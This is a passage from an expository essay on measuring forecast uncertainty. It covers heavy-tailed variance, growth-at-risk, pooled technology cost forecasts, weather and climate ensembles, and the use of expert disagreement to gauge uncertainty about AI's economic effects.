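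A distribution with a power-law tail has a finite variance only if the tail exponent α is greater than 2. The tail's density is proportional to x^(−α−1), so the contribution of large values to the variance is proportional to ∫ x² · x^(−α−1) dx = ∫ x^(1−α) dx, which is infinite when α is 2 or less. Any actual sample from such a distribution still has a finite variance, but it tends to keep growing as the record lengthens and larger extremes arrive.

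The sampling error of an estimated variance depends on the average fourth power of the data, which the same calculation shows is finite only if α is greater than 4. A quantity with an exponent of 3 therefore has a finite variance, but any estimate of that variance has an infinite standard error. The estimate still improves with more data, but its typical error shrinks with the cube root of n instead of the square root, so halving the error takes eight times as many observations instead of four.

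Student's t distribution, a bell curve with power-law tails, shows how quickly the problem grows. The typical error in its estimated variance is:

| Tail exponent | 10 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution (no power-law tail) | 47% | 14% |
| 20 | 51% | 15% |
| 7 | 65% | 20% |
| 5 | 91% | 28% |
| 4 or below | infinite | infinite |

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, has pressed this objection the furthest. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which Taleb co-wrote, gives the example of wealth distributed so that 20% of people hold 80% of it, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 1.13. An average from such a distribution needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 normal ones. At an exponent of 1 or below, there is no average to estimate. Taleb also objects to the common assumption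 that ordinary statistics will work if the variance is finite. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), an average needs 120 observations from a Student's t distribution with an exponent of 3 to be as reliable as an average of 30 normal ones, and 543 from a one-sided power law with the same exponent. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, repeats Taleb's rule of thumb that anything with an exponent of 2.5 or below is practically unpredictable.

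Those figures concern averages, and spread is even harder to predict. A variance is an average of squares, and squaring a variable halves its tail exponent, because the chance that x² exceeds y is the chance that x exceeds √y. If we apply Taleb's rule to the squares, the variance becomes practically unpredictable when the original variable's exponent is 5 or below. Between 2.5 and 5, a forecaster could estimate the average tolerably well but could hardly estimate the variance at all, whereas the variance of share price changes is easier to predict than their average.

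Whether this matters for economic growth depends on the tail exponent of growth. Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), in *When Is Growth at Risk?*, fitted Student-type distributions to quarterly GDP growth in eleven rich countries. Their central estimates of the exponent were 7 for the United Kingdom, 21 for the United States, and 10 or more everywhere else. If these are right, heavy tails make the variance of growth only somewhat harder to estimate than it would be under a normal distribution. But the data end before the Covid-19 pandemic, and a sample of about 150 quarters contains few extreme ones.

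### Growth at risk

A forecaster could get around the shortage of GDP figures if something measured more often predicted when growth would become less certain. Growth at risk is an attempt to do this using financial conditions. It is the growth rate that an economy has only a 5% chance of falling below, given those conditions today.

The idea comes from *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019), which used US data from 1973 onwards and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's weekly index of financial conditions, built from 105 measures of credit, borrowing and market stress. It used quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the outcome instead of its average. Ordinary regression penalises misses on both sides of the fitted line equally. To estimate the 5th percentile, quantile regression penalises an outcome below the line 19 times as heavily as one the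 same distance above it, which pushes the line down until about 5% of outcomes fall below it.

The lower percentiles of growth over the next quarter and year moved a great deal with financial conditions, while the upper ones hardly moved. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone's explanation is that when credit tightens, the median forecast falls and the distribution widens. Both effects lower the bottom of the range, but they cancel out at the top. Current GDP growth helped to predict the median but was little help in predicting the tails. In *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk* (2018), Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues found the same asymmetry across 11 advanced economies. *Understanding Growth-at-Risk* gives a simpler interpretation, in which the economy switches between a state of fast, steady growth and one of slow, erratic growth. This is close to the coin with calm and turbulent years, except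 that turbulent years are also worse on average.

Plagborg-Møller and colleagues tested the idea in 13 countries and were pessimistic. Because financial and economic indicators tend to move together, the team separated what the two have in common from what is specific to finance. The part specific to finance added almost nothing to forecasts for 1984 to 2019. None of their models predicted the 2008 recession, and the forecast variance rose only some quarters after it began.

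They also measured how precisely they could estimate each feature of the forecast distribution, generously assuming that their model was correct. They could estimate the average fairly precisely, but not the standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) or kurtosis (how much weight is in its tails). The estimated probability of a recession varied over time, but almost entirely because the average did. The predictors of volatility also differed between countries. Even by a lenient standard, only the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates predicted volatility in more than five of the 13 countries. This evidence suggests that the outcome for GDP is easier to forecast than the spread of possible outcomes.

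Mark Gertler, an economist who commented on the paper, attributed much of the trouble to the rarity of crises. The United States had had only one major financial crisis since the Second World War. Rapid credit growth tends to precede crises, but in the international data he cited, a crisis followed only 4.9% of credit booms, compared with 2.8% of other periods. He also pointed out that the test was hard to pass because it did not count information in financial data that economic indicators also contained.

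The best recent evidence on the other side comes from Amburgey and McCracken (2023), in *Growth-at-Risk is Investment-at-Risk*, which they revised in August 2025. They forecast US growth from 1988 to 2019 using only figures available at the time, once with past growth alone and once with the financial index added. They scored each forecast with the same lopsided penalty that quantile regression uses. Adding the index changed the average loss as follows:

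| Percentile of GDP growth | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 46% lower | 46% lower |
| 50th | 9.5% higher | 9.4% higher |
| 95th | 2.7% higher | 4.8% higher |

The index greatly improved forecasts of the bad tail but worsened forecasts of the median, so even in slow data a forecaster can sometimes predict part of the spread without being able to improve the central forecast. This evidence is weaker because the baseline used only past growth, while Plagborg-Møller and colleagues used a wide range of monthly indicators in theirs. The gain also depends on about six quarters (5% of 127), mostly in three recessions.

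In *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (November 2026), Du, Escanciano and Pei found mixed evidence that financial indicators improve forecasts of average growth in the worst 10% of cases for the G7 countries. For the United States, a model using only past growth missed information in financial indicators (p = 0.0009, or 0.012 after correcting for the number of tests). For the other six countries, the evidence was not significant after that correction. A standard selection method chose among 64 candidate predictors and picked no financial ones for the United States, and the larger model beat the growth-only one in Japan alone. A model limited to a few hand-picked financial indicators did better in five of the seven countries, but Du and colleagues call that exploratory because they chose the indicators after seeing the test results.

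Coverage was also poor. Growth fell below the forecast 10th percentile 7% of the time in the United States, 21% in France and 23% in Italy. Over 70 forecasts, 23% is 16 misses, while a calibrated forecaster would expect seven, give or take two or three. So the link between financial stress and bad growth looks real in the United States, but no one has found a version that works well in other countries.

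Forecasters sometimes use judgement to make up for slow or scarce data. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, report that in December 2007 staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the chance of negative growth at about 15%, while a survey of professional forecasters showed little downside risk. They attribute the difference to the bank's daily contact with Wall Street and its supervision of large banks.

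### Fifty-three technologies in place of one

The most encouraging results with slow data concern technology costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived how forecast errors should grow with the horizon and tested the result on dozens of technologies together.

Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year y changes by a steady trend μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster takes the average of the last m yearly changes as the trend and extends it τ years ahead. The error then has two parts. One is the sum of τ future shocks, whose variance is τK². The other is the error in the estimated trend, which has variance K²/m and grows τ-fold by the end of the forecast, to a variance of τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

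variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

Shocks cause more forecast error than a misjudged trend when the forecast horizon is shorter than the historical record. The two contribute equally when the horizon and the record are the same length, and the misjudged trend contributes more beyond that.

The forecaster doesn't know K and has to estimate it from the same m changes. Call the estimate K̂. It will sometimes be much too small, which makes the error look enormous by comparison, and on average this inflates the squared ratio by (m − 1)/(m − 3):

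average of (error/K̂)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

With five past changes, the inflation factor is 2, and the typical error ten years ahead is √60 = 7.7 times the estimated yearly volatility. With 16 past changes, it is 4.3 times. The ratio of the error to the estimated volatility follows a Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, so its tail exponent is also m − 1. A short record therefore produces heavy tails even if every shock is normally distributed, and with five past changes the exponent is 4.

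Neither μ nor K appears on the right-hand side of the formula, so the errors for transistors and for acrylic fibre should follow the same curve once they are divided by each technology's volatility. A forecaster can therefore study them as one large sample.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Many of the records had only 15 or 20 yearly figures. From each possible starting year, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies.

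The likely reason is that shocks carry over, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. When Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each year's random disturbance persist into the next year's change, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly all horizons, and their distribution fitted too. They found little evidence of heavy tails beyond those of the t distribution. The errors also shrank as the records used grew longer, up to 16 years, as expected if the trends were stable.

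However, they chose the 63% to fit the forecast errors, and a direct estimate from the cost records gave about 25%, which does not fit those errors. They also selected the 53 technologies in hindsight. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave out nuclear power because its costs would rise. And 39 of the 53 are chemicals, many with records that stop in 1972.

Pooling gives evidence about the features that technologies share, such as how errors grow with the horizon and how heavy their tails are, though it doesn't give a better estimate of any one technology's volatility. This evidence lets a forecaster state realistic ranges for a technology with a short record. Starting from a 2013 price of 82 cents per watt, Farmer and Lafond forecast a median solar panel price of about 15 cents in 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. They put the chance that panels would cost more in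 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The range is very wide, but the test on other technologies gives good reason to trust it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) extended the method to forecasts based on cumulative production instead of time. The two methods' errors usually had the same sign and similar size, so they tend to fail on the same occasions.

In the pooled data, technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. Volatility, K, is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, and this line accounts for 87% of the variation in K. A forecaster who knew only that a new technology's log cost was falling by 0.3 a year could therefore guess a volatility of about 0.25.

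Pooling helps less when the series are correlated. If 53 independent technologies each had ten yearly changes and the same true variance, the pooled estimate of that variance would have an error of 6.5%, compared with 47% for a single technology. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the 53 would provide about as much information as four independent technologies, and the error would be 24%. Chemicals that share raw materials and energy prices are probably correlated. A shock that hit all technologies at once would leave a forecaster with something close to a single observation.

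### Quantiles and tail models

Besides pooling, forecasters can deal with heavy tails by using quantiles instead of the variance. Quantiles exist however heavy the tail is, and one extreme value can't distort them much. Even when the variance is infinite, a forecaster can estimate the range that holds the middle half of outcomes. Taleb's co-written paper makes a related concession, that the probability of exceeding a given level may be forecastable when the average is not.

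Quantiles far from the centre are still hard to estimate from few data. There is a 60% chance that none of ten observations falls in the lowest 5% of the distribution. The 188 quarters of US growth from 1973 to 2019 contain about nine in that range, and those nine cluster in recessions. The 5th percentile also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes below it are.

Extreme value theory is designed for that region. Its main result is that for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold follow approximately one family of curves, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The chance of exceeding a threshold u by more than x, given that the outcome exceeds u, is close to

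(1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ),

where s sets the scale and, for power-law tails, ξ = 1/α. A forecaster can fit this curve to the largest observations and extrapolate beyond the worst event on record.

The extrapolation depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that output falls by more than 3%, and larger falls follow a power law. The chance of a fall of more than 12%, four times as large, is then 1 in 320 if the exponent is 2 and about 1 in 5,000 if it is 4. Estimating the exponent from k extreme observations leaves a typical relative error of about 1/√k, so nine bad quarters would give an estimate like 3 plus or minus 1, which is consistent with both 2 and 4. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025), in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, point out that the usual methods implicitly assume the exponent never changes. Their alternative drops that assumption and gave better forecasts in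 their simulations, but it can't make up for a lack of extreme events in the record.

### When the process itself changes

All three replies depend on the future resembling some past record. A structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates the data, can make any record misleading. Lucrezia Reichlin, a co-author of the pessimistic study, suggested in Brookings's summary of *When Is Growth at Risk?* (2020) that the link between financial markets and the economy changes over time, which would explain why a good predictor of recessions in one decade fails in the next. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues report that Federal Reserve staff stopped using their two-year forecast of the range of economic risks when Covid-19 arrived because they judged it unreliable. Amburgey and McCracken leave the pandemic out of their main test.

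Farmer and Lafond partly address this problem. They measured errors on real records, and several technologies in their data went through breaks, so the errors include the effects of those breaks. Their ranges therefore allow for breaks of the kind and frequency seen in past technologies.

AI could cause a different kind of break that changes many trends at once. Pooling would then fail because the series would no longer be independent. The quantiles would describe the economy before the break, and extreme value theory would extrapolate from the tail of the old distribution. It would be natural to pool earlier technologies that transformed whole economies, such as steam power and electricity, but there are only a few.

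A break would also take a long time to detect in yearly data. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and its average rises permanently from 2% to 3%, it takes 16 years for the average since the rise to be two standard errors above the old one.

Farmer and Lafond's formula shows how much a break can matter. Suppose growth has averaged 2% over 40 years with a standard deviation of 2 points. Over the next ten years, the formula gives expected total growth of about 20 points with a standard deviation of 7.3. Economists disagree widely about how far AI could raise growth, but if growth rose to 5% a year, the total would be 50 points, more than four standard deviations above the forecast. The formula gives that outcome almost no probability because nothing like it happened in the previous 40 years.

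A careful forecaster would add the possibility of a break by hand. If the chance of such a rise is q, the variance increases by q(1 − q) × 30², the same expression as for a yes/no question. With q at 10%, the standard deviation of ten-year growth goes from 7.3 to 11.6 points, and with q at 30% it goes to 15.5. Most of the spread comes from q, which is itself an outcome forecast, the probability that AI transforms the economy within ten years, so the forecaster can't know the spread any better than they know q.

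## Ensemble spread in weather and climate forecasting

Weather forecasters can run a physical model of the atmosphere many times, with small differences between the runs, and measure how far the results drift apart. This means they don't have to infer spread from a short record of past changes. They have tested these measurements on thousands of cases, since the weather they forecast arrives within days. Climate scientists use similar methods for outcomes that are decades away, so they can check much less.

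### How a weather ensemble works

An ensemble is a set of model runs, called members, for the same target. The average of the members, the ensemble mean, serves as the outcome forecast, and their standard deviation is the spread. Forecasters don't know the atmosphere's exact starting state, and their model only approximates its physics, so ensembles vary the starting state, the details of the model or both (Roulston, 2005).

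The usual standard of comparison is the ensemble at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes its 50 members, which each run for 15 days on a grid with a spacing of about 9 km. The centre varies their starting states by estimating the current weather several times and by adding the disturbances that it calculates will grow fastest. During each run, the model makes random changes to its formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as turbulence.

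Small errors in a weather forecast grow fastest along the storm tracks of the middle latitudes, where warm and cold air meet, so the ensemble's spread depends on the day's weather map. Forecasters can calculate this spread from the equations of motion, whereas spread in financial markets is predictable because large price movements cluster in time.

The members are useful as a measure of uncertainty only if the real weather behaves like one more member. Suppose that on a given day the members and the outcome are all independent draws from one distribution with variance σ². The outcome misses the distribution's true mean with variance σ². The average of M members also misses it, with variance σ²/M. The two misses are independent, so their variances add:

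expected squared error of the ensemble mean = σ² + σ²/M = σ² × (M + 1)/M.

With 50 members and a spread of 2 degrees, the variance is 4 and the expected squared error is 4 × 51/50 = 4.08, a typical error of 2.02 degrees. With five members, the expected squared error would be 4.8 and the typical error 2.19 degrees. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, note that the relation holds as long as the outcome could swap places with any member without changing the statistics, which is a weaker condition than independence.

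Forecasters usually report the spread–error ratio, which is the spread divided by the typical error of the ensemble mean, with a correction for the number of members. Meteorologists often call it the spread–skill ratio, where "skill" means error. The ideal ratio is 1. If the forecasts have no constant bias, a lower ratio suggests that the spread is too narrow and a higher one that it is too wide. A constant bias adds to the error, which makes a good spread look too narrow.

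### Right on average

The relation describes an average over many forecasts, so an ensemble can satisfy it and still have the wrong spread on individual days. Suppose half of all days have a true variance of 1 and the other half a true variance of 7. An ensemble with a variance of 4 every day satisfies the relation exactly but gives no information about which days are more uncertain. The constant interval for the coin had the same fault, since its coverage was right over a century but not in any particular year.

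Dirkson and Buehner identify another way a flawed ensemble can pass the spread–error test. Suppose the temperature at some place varies around its seasonal normal with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, but the ensemble members vary with a standard deviation of 6. Let the correlation be 0.80 between any two members and 0.78 between a member and the real temperature. For a large ensemble, the spread and the typical error are then both 2.7 degrees. Yet when the ensemble mean is 10 degrees above normal, the real temperature averages only about 8 above. Several weather centres tune their ensembles on the spread–error relation alone, and Dirkson and Buehner warn that this can improve the match between spread and error while making forecasts worse. They would also check whether the forecasts have the right average, long-run variance and correlation with the truth.

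### Which days will be harder

Someone deciding whether to cancel tomorrow's event wants to know if the forecast is more uncertain than usual. The traditional test of whether ensemble spread indicates this is the correlation, over many days, between the spread and the size of the forecast error. In the early 1990s, low correlations disappointed many meteorologists.

Houtekamer showed in 1993 why a low correlation is no proof of a bad ensemble. The model in that paper treats the logarithm of the spread as normally distributed from day to day with a standard deviation β, and the error as a random draw from a normal distribution with that day's spread. The ensemble is perfect by construction. The correlation between the spread σ and the absolute error is then

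√(2/π) × √[(1 − e^(−β²)) / (1 − (2/π)e^(−β²))].

| β | About two-thirds of days have a spread within this factor of the typical one | Correlation for a perfect ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.70 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.80 |

A single day's forecast error is a noisy measure of that day's spread, just as a single day's currency return is a noisy measure of that day's volatility. If the spread hardly varies, errors differ almost entirely by chance, so the correlation between spread and error is close to zero. However much the spread varies, the correlation can't exceed √(2/π), or about 0.80.

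Grimit and Mass report in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty* that β in real ensembles is typically between 0.3 and 0.5, so the best correlation one can hope for is about 0.36 to 0.53. Correlations in studies of real forecasts generally stay below 0.6 or 0.7, and many are much lower. In *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, Hopson, Weiss and Webster found correlations of 0.33 to 0.41 for ECMWF's rainfall forecasts in the Brahmaputra basin, at lead times from one to ten days. They then treated a randomly chosen ensemble member as the real rainfall, to find what the same ensemble would score if it were perfect. This gave 0.49 to 0.68, so the forecasts fell short of a perfect ensemble, but by much less than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

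The correlation between an ensemble's variance and its squared error has an even lower ceiling of √(1/3), or about 0.58. Squaring this gives one third, which is also the limit on R² for GARCH forecasts scored against squared daily returns. Economists got around this limit by adding up squared five-minute returns. Meteorologists can't do the same for a single temperature forecast, so they group days with similar spread and compare each group's average squared error with its average variance. The correlation is then close to 1 for a perfect ensemble.

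Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, concluded from the statistics that spread should predict error best in places where it varies a lot from day to day, and on days when it is unusually large or small. The first conclusion held across the map in the US weather service's operational ensemble. Two winters of forecasts were too few to explain why, so the researchers ran a simpler model of the atmosphere on 21 winters of observed weather. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* reports that spread varied most over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic, where slow shifts in the jet stream alter how fast errors grow.

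The number of members also limits how accurately the spread measures uncertainty. A variance estimated from 11 members has a typical error of 45%, and one from 50 members has an error of 20%. On some days, an ensemble therefore has an unusually large spread only by chance, and the forecast errors on those days are smaller on average than the spread implied. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, measured this effect by simulating perfect ensembles. In one of their settings, the true variance differs from day to day by about a quarter of its average. For each extra unit of variance in the ensemble, the expected squared error then rises by only 0.24 with 11 members and 0.61 with 51, compared with 1 for an unlimited ensemble. An analyst who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that the model was at fault.

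Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts from a perfect 50-member ensemble with β at 0.5. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for whole distributions in which lower is better. The CRPS is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between one member and another. Using each day's spread gave a skill of 0.06 relative to applying the long-run distribution of errors every day. Most of the gain came on days when the spread was extreme.

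For comparison, a recent machine-learned ensemble forecast the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface five days ahead, and its forecast departures from the seasonal normal had a correlation of 0.945 with the observed ones. For a well-calibrated forecast, that corresponds to a skill of about 0.89 relative to always forecasting the normal. The measures differ, but it is clear enough that weather a few days ahead is highly predictable and that day-to-day variation in spread adds a modest refinement. The reverse is true of share prices.

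Hopson and colleagues also built a statistical model that needs less computation than an ensemble. Its expected error depends only on how much rain is forecast, since forecasts of heavy rain have larger errors. The model predicted the size of the errors slightly better than the ensemble's spread did at short lead times, and slightly worse at long ones. An ensemble whose spread predicts error better than a constant spread does may still do no better than a simple rule of this kind.

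### Machine-learned ensembles

The first weather models trained on past data, rather than built from physical equations, predicted outcomes well but represented ensemble spread poorly. Their training minimised squared error, which gave the best central forecast but removed information about uncertainty. If a storm is equally likely to pass to the north or the south, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is a weak blur over both tracks. The ensemble members then all predict much the same blur. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* explains that the spread shrinks as a result, and the forecast probabilities no longer match how often events occur.

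Newer models learn from a proper score such as the CRPS, which improves when ensemble members are closer to the outcome and when they differ more from one another. A model therefore scores best on average when its members' spread matches the forecast's actual uncertainty. GenCast, the diffusion model that Google DeepMind introduced in *GenCast* (2023), instead turns random noise into a weather map in small steps. It beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable and lead time.

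Ensemble forecasting no longer takes a large computer. Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, trained an ensemble in 2.7 days on a single graphics processor. For 2022, its CRPS was 8.3% lower on average than that of ECMWF's physical ensemble over one to ten days ahead. Its spread–error ratio averaged 0.99 and stayed closer to 1 than those of the other ensembles in the benchmark. Five days before 19 July 2022, when England first passed 40°C, its members' temperature forecasts for England and northern France ranged from 4.1 to 12.1 degrees above normal. The ensemble mean was 7.7 degrees above normal and the outcome was 9.35.

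Cheon also found that the model's random element adds differences between forecasts mainly in the tropics, but that these differences grow fastest in the storm tracks over the next three days. The map of growth has a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of atmospheric instability, though the training did not specify that pattern. This is some evidence that the network has learned how errors grow in the atmosphere, rather than only how to match an average.

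Other machine-learned ensembles are less well calibrated. For upper-air variables, the ratio differed from 1 by an average of 0.007 for Cheon's ensemble and by 0.015 to 0.106 for the others in the benchmark. Polichtchouk and colleagues compared 207 forecasts from October 2025 to May 2026 and found that ECMWF's own machine-learned ensemble had far too much spread in the first days, although beyond day ten its ratio was closer to 1 than the physical ensemble's. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* notes that the machine-learned ensemble used starting disturbances of the same size as the physical ensemble's. ECMWF introduced a new version, trained with a different score, in May 2026.

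Good average ratios can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. For tropical cyclones, the machine-learned ensemble in the same comparison underestimated maximum winds by 23 to 30 knots beyond the first 12 hours, and its spread was much smaller than its error. The physical ensemble, which had a finer grid, underestimated them by 10 to 15 knots, and its spread was closer to its error. A ratio calculated point by point on the map also doesn't measure the spread of a regional average, which depends on whether errors at neighbouring points are correlated. The same problem arises with the ten yes/no events, which might all depend on one breakthrough.

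### Splitting the uncertainty in climate forecasts

Climate scientists cannot yet check forecasts for the 2080s against outcomes, and ensembles that vary only the starting state would miss most of the uncertainty. They therefore compare different models, mainly using results from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres around the world run the same experiments on their own models.

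*The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) splits the variance in climate projections into three parts. It uses 15 models from the third phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, each run under three scenarios for future emissions, and fits a smooth curve to each run. Fluctuations around the curves measure internal variability, the natural variation that would occur without any change in greenhouse gases. Differences between the models' curves under the same scenario measure model uncertainty. Differences between scenarios, after averaging over the models, measure scenario uncertainty.

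Suppose one model predicts 1.5 degrees of warming by 2060 under low emissions and 2.5 under high, while another predicts 2.5 and 3.5. The models differ by 1 degree under each scenario, which gives a variance of 0.25. The average prediction is 2 degrees under low emissions and 3 under high, so the difference between scenarios adds another 0.25. If natural fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, they add 0.01. The total variance is 0.51, which is a standard deviation of 0.71 degrees.

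Each source's share of the uncertainty changes with the horizon. For the first decade ahead, internal variability made up 40% to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest source almost everywhere and made up more than 70% at high latitudes. By the ninth, the choice of scenario dominated over much of the globe. Total uncertainty and expected warming both grew with the horizon. As a fraction of the expected warming, uncertainty was smallest about 40 years ahead for the global average and about 65 years ahead for the British Isles. Forecasts of volatility in stock prices, by contrast, are best one day ahead and lose their skill within months.

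The split is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. In 2007, Cox and Stephenson used a simple climate model and put the contribution of internal variability 40 years ahead at about four times Hawkins and Sutton's figure. Scenario uncertainty comes from three emission paths without assigned probabilities. Its variance depends on which paths the scenario writers chose, so adding a fourth, more extreme path would have raised it even with no new information about the world.

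### Why a collection of models is not a sample

ECMWF designs the 50 members of its ensemble to represent its uncertainty. A climate ensemble instead consists of whichever models research centres happened to build and submit, so climate scientists call it an "ensemble of opportunity". Hawkins and Sutton acknowledge that theirs did not appear to cover the full range of models consistent with the observed record.

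The models are also related, because centres borrow code from one another, use the same approximations for clouds and adjust their models to the same observations. For example, the project's sixth phase, CMIP6, includes two British models, HadGEM3 and UKESM1. UKESM1 is built by adding chemistry and ecosystems to HadGEM3, so it would be a mistake to count the two as independent estimates.

Suppose 30 models have errors of equal variance, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. The average of all 30 is then only about as accurate as the average of two independent models. The spread across models also understates their error, because half of each model's error variance is common to all of them and doesn't show up when they are compared. An analyst who used the standard deviation across models to estimate a model's typical error would get a figure about 29% too low, and adding more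 models of the same kind wouldn't help. The climate working paper *Probabilistic regional and seasonal predictions of twenty-first century temperature and precipitation* similarly argues that published methods understate uncertainty because they explore too little of the possible model error.

CMIP6 then showed that the spread can also be too wide. Its models' estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7°C in the previous phase. Several models, including the two British models, were above 5°C, and scientists called these the "hot models". Many of them simulated faster warming over recent decades than thermometers recorded.

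In the same period the evidence about the real climate improved. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave a likely range for sensitivity of 1.5–4.5°C. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C, using the warming observed since the nineteenth century, reconstructions of ancient climates and studies of individual processes such as cloud changes. The assessed uncertainty halved while the spread among models grew by almost half, so anyone using model spread to measure scientific uncertainty would have wrongly concluded that it had increased.

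The 2021 assessment also stopped using the raw range of model results as its forecast of global temperature. Instead, it combined studies that favoured models whose past warming matched observations with a simple climate model set to the assessed climate sensitivity. This lowered the forecast for high emissions.

Other researchers weight the models one by one. A common formula reduces a model's weight as its distance from the observations grows, then divides the weight among near-duplicates, so that two identical copies count as one model. Researchers must judge how far from the observations is too far and how similar models must be to count as near-duplicates. A model can also match the historical record and still be wrong, because particles from pollution have hidden part of the warming from greenhouse gases, and errors in the two effects can cancel out.

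### Ensembles that understate what is predictable

In forecasts from a few weeks to several years ahead, the mean of some ensembles sometimes correlates better with the observations than with the individual members. This is a surprising fault, because one would expect an ensemble to predict its own members at least as well as it predicts the real world. Climate scientists call it the signal-to-noise paradox. The best-known case is the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that strongly influences whether northern Europe has a mild, wet winter or a cold, dry one.

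Suppose the winter index of the oscillation has a standard deviation of 1, both in reality and in every member of a very large ensemble. Suppose also that the ensemble mean has a correlation of 0.6 with the real index but 0.4 with a typical member. Then 36% of the variance in the real index is predictable, compared with 16% in a typical member. A forecaster who relied on the ensemble's spread would state a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.16) = 0.92. Multiplying the ensemble mean by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 would reduce the typical error to √(1 − 0.36) = 0.80, so the ensemble can produce a better forecast than its spread suggests.

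How common this is remains disputed. Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, cite strong evidence of it in a British seasonal system. In their own tests of ECMWF's model, which had 100 members but only 80 start dates from 2001 to 2020, they found a ratio of about 1.5 for winter values averaged over days 16 to 45. A coarser version of the model, run with ten members from 3,120 start dates between 1959 and 2023, gave a ratio of about 1 for daily values, as a reliable ensemble should.

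Some of the daily results in the smaller set were combinations of statistics that can't occur in an unlimited sample, so chance explains part of the paradox. The comparison is imperfect because the long record tested daily values and the clearest anomaly was in monthly averages. Researchers have proposed physical causes, such as weak links between the tropics and the Atlantic in the models, and statistical ones, such as decades in which the oscillation happened to be easier to predict, but they haven't agreed on any of them. Twenty years of data were not enough to show whether an ensemble that forecasters run every week had the right spread.

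### What AI forecasters can borrow

Verifying a forecast of spread takes many cases. By the arithmetic that called for 201 years of growth figures, checking average variance against average squared error to within about 10% takes about 200 independent cases. Spaeth and Roberts sort their forecasts into six groups to check that spread also identifies the harder cases, and the same precision in each group takes about 1,200 cases in total. Cheon had 700 start times in a single test year, at every point on the globe, which is a lot of evidence even though neighbouring days and places are correlated. A question such as how much AI will change employment by 2035 supplies only one case, and its answer is nine years away.

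Like AI forecasters, climate scientists cannot yet check their long-range forecasts, such as those for the 2080s, against outcomes. But climate models rest on the conservation of energy and on laboratory measurements of carbon dioxide's properties, while models of AI's economic effects rest on assumptions, such as how easily firms replace workers with software, that economists estimate from earlier technologies. The partial checks used on climate models are easier to apply to AI. A modeller can start a model of AI progress in 2020, give it only what people knew then, and see whether it predicts faster progress than actually occurred.

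A forecast of AI's effect on employment could also follow the Hawkins–Sutton partition, dividing its uncertainty into ordinary fluctuations in the labour market, differences between economic models, and differences between scenarios for what governments and companies decide to do. Research can reduce the uncertainty from models but can do little about ordinary fluctuations, and the uncertainty from scenarios depends on choices that the forecast itself may influence. A single spread that combines all three would hide which of them a planner could act on.

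Varying the inputs of one model of AI progress gives a spread of forecasts that doesn't account for errors in the model's structure. Collecting published forecasts brings in more model structures, but it produces an ensemble of opportunity, in which the forecasters have read the same papers and may share the same mistakes.

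## Disagreement among forecasters as a measure of uncertainty

AI forecasting has no ensemble of well-tested models, but researchers can ask a panel of experts for a number and measure how far apart the answers are. This spread is a sound guide to uncertainty only if the experts make different mistakes, because a mistake they all share does not push their answers apart. Many readers nevertheless take a wide spread to mean that the future is uncertain and a narrow one to mean that experts understand it well.

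### Adding up a panel's variance

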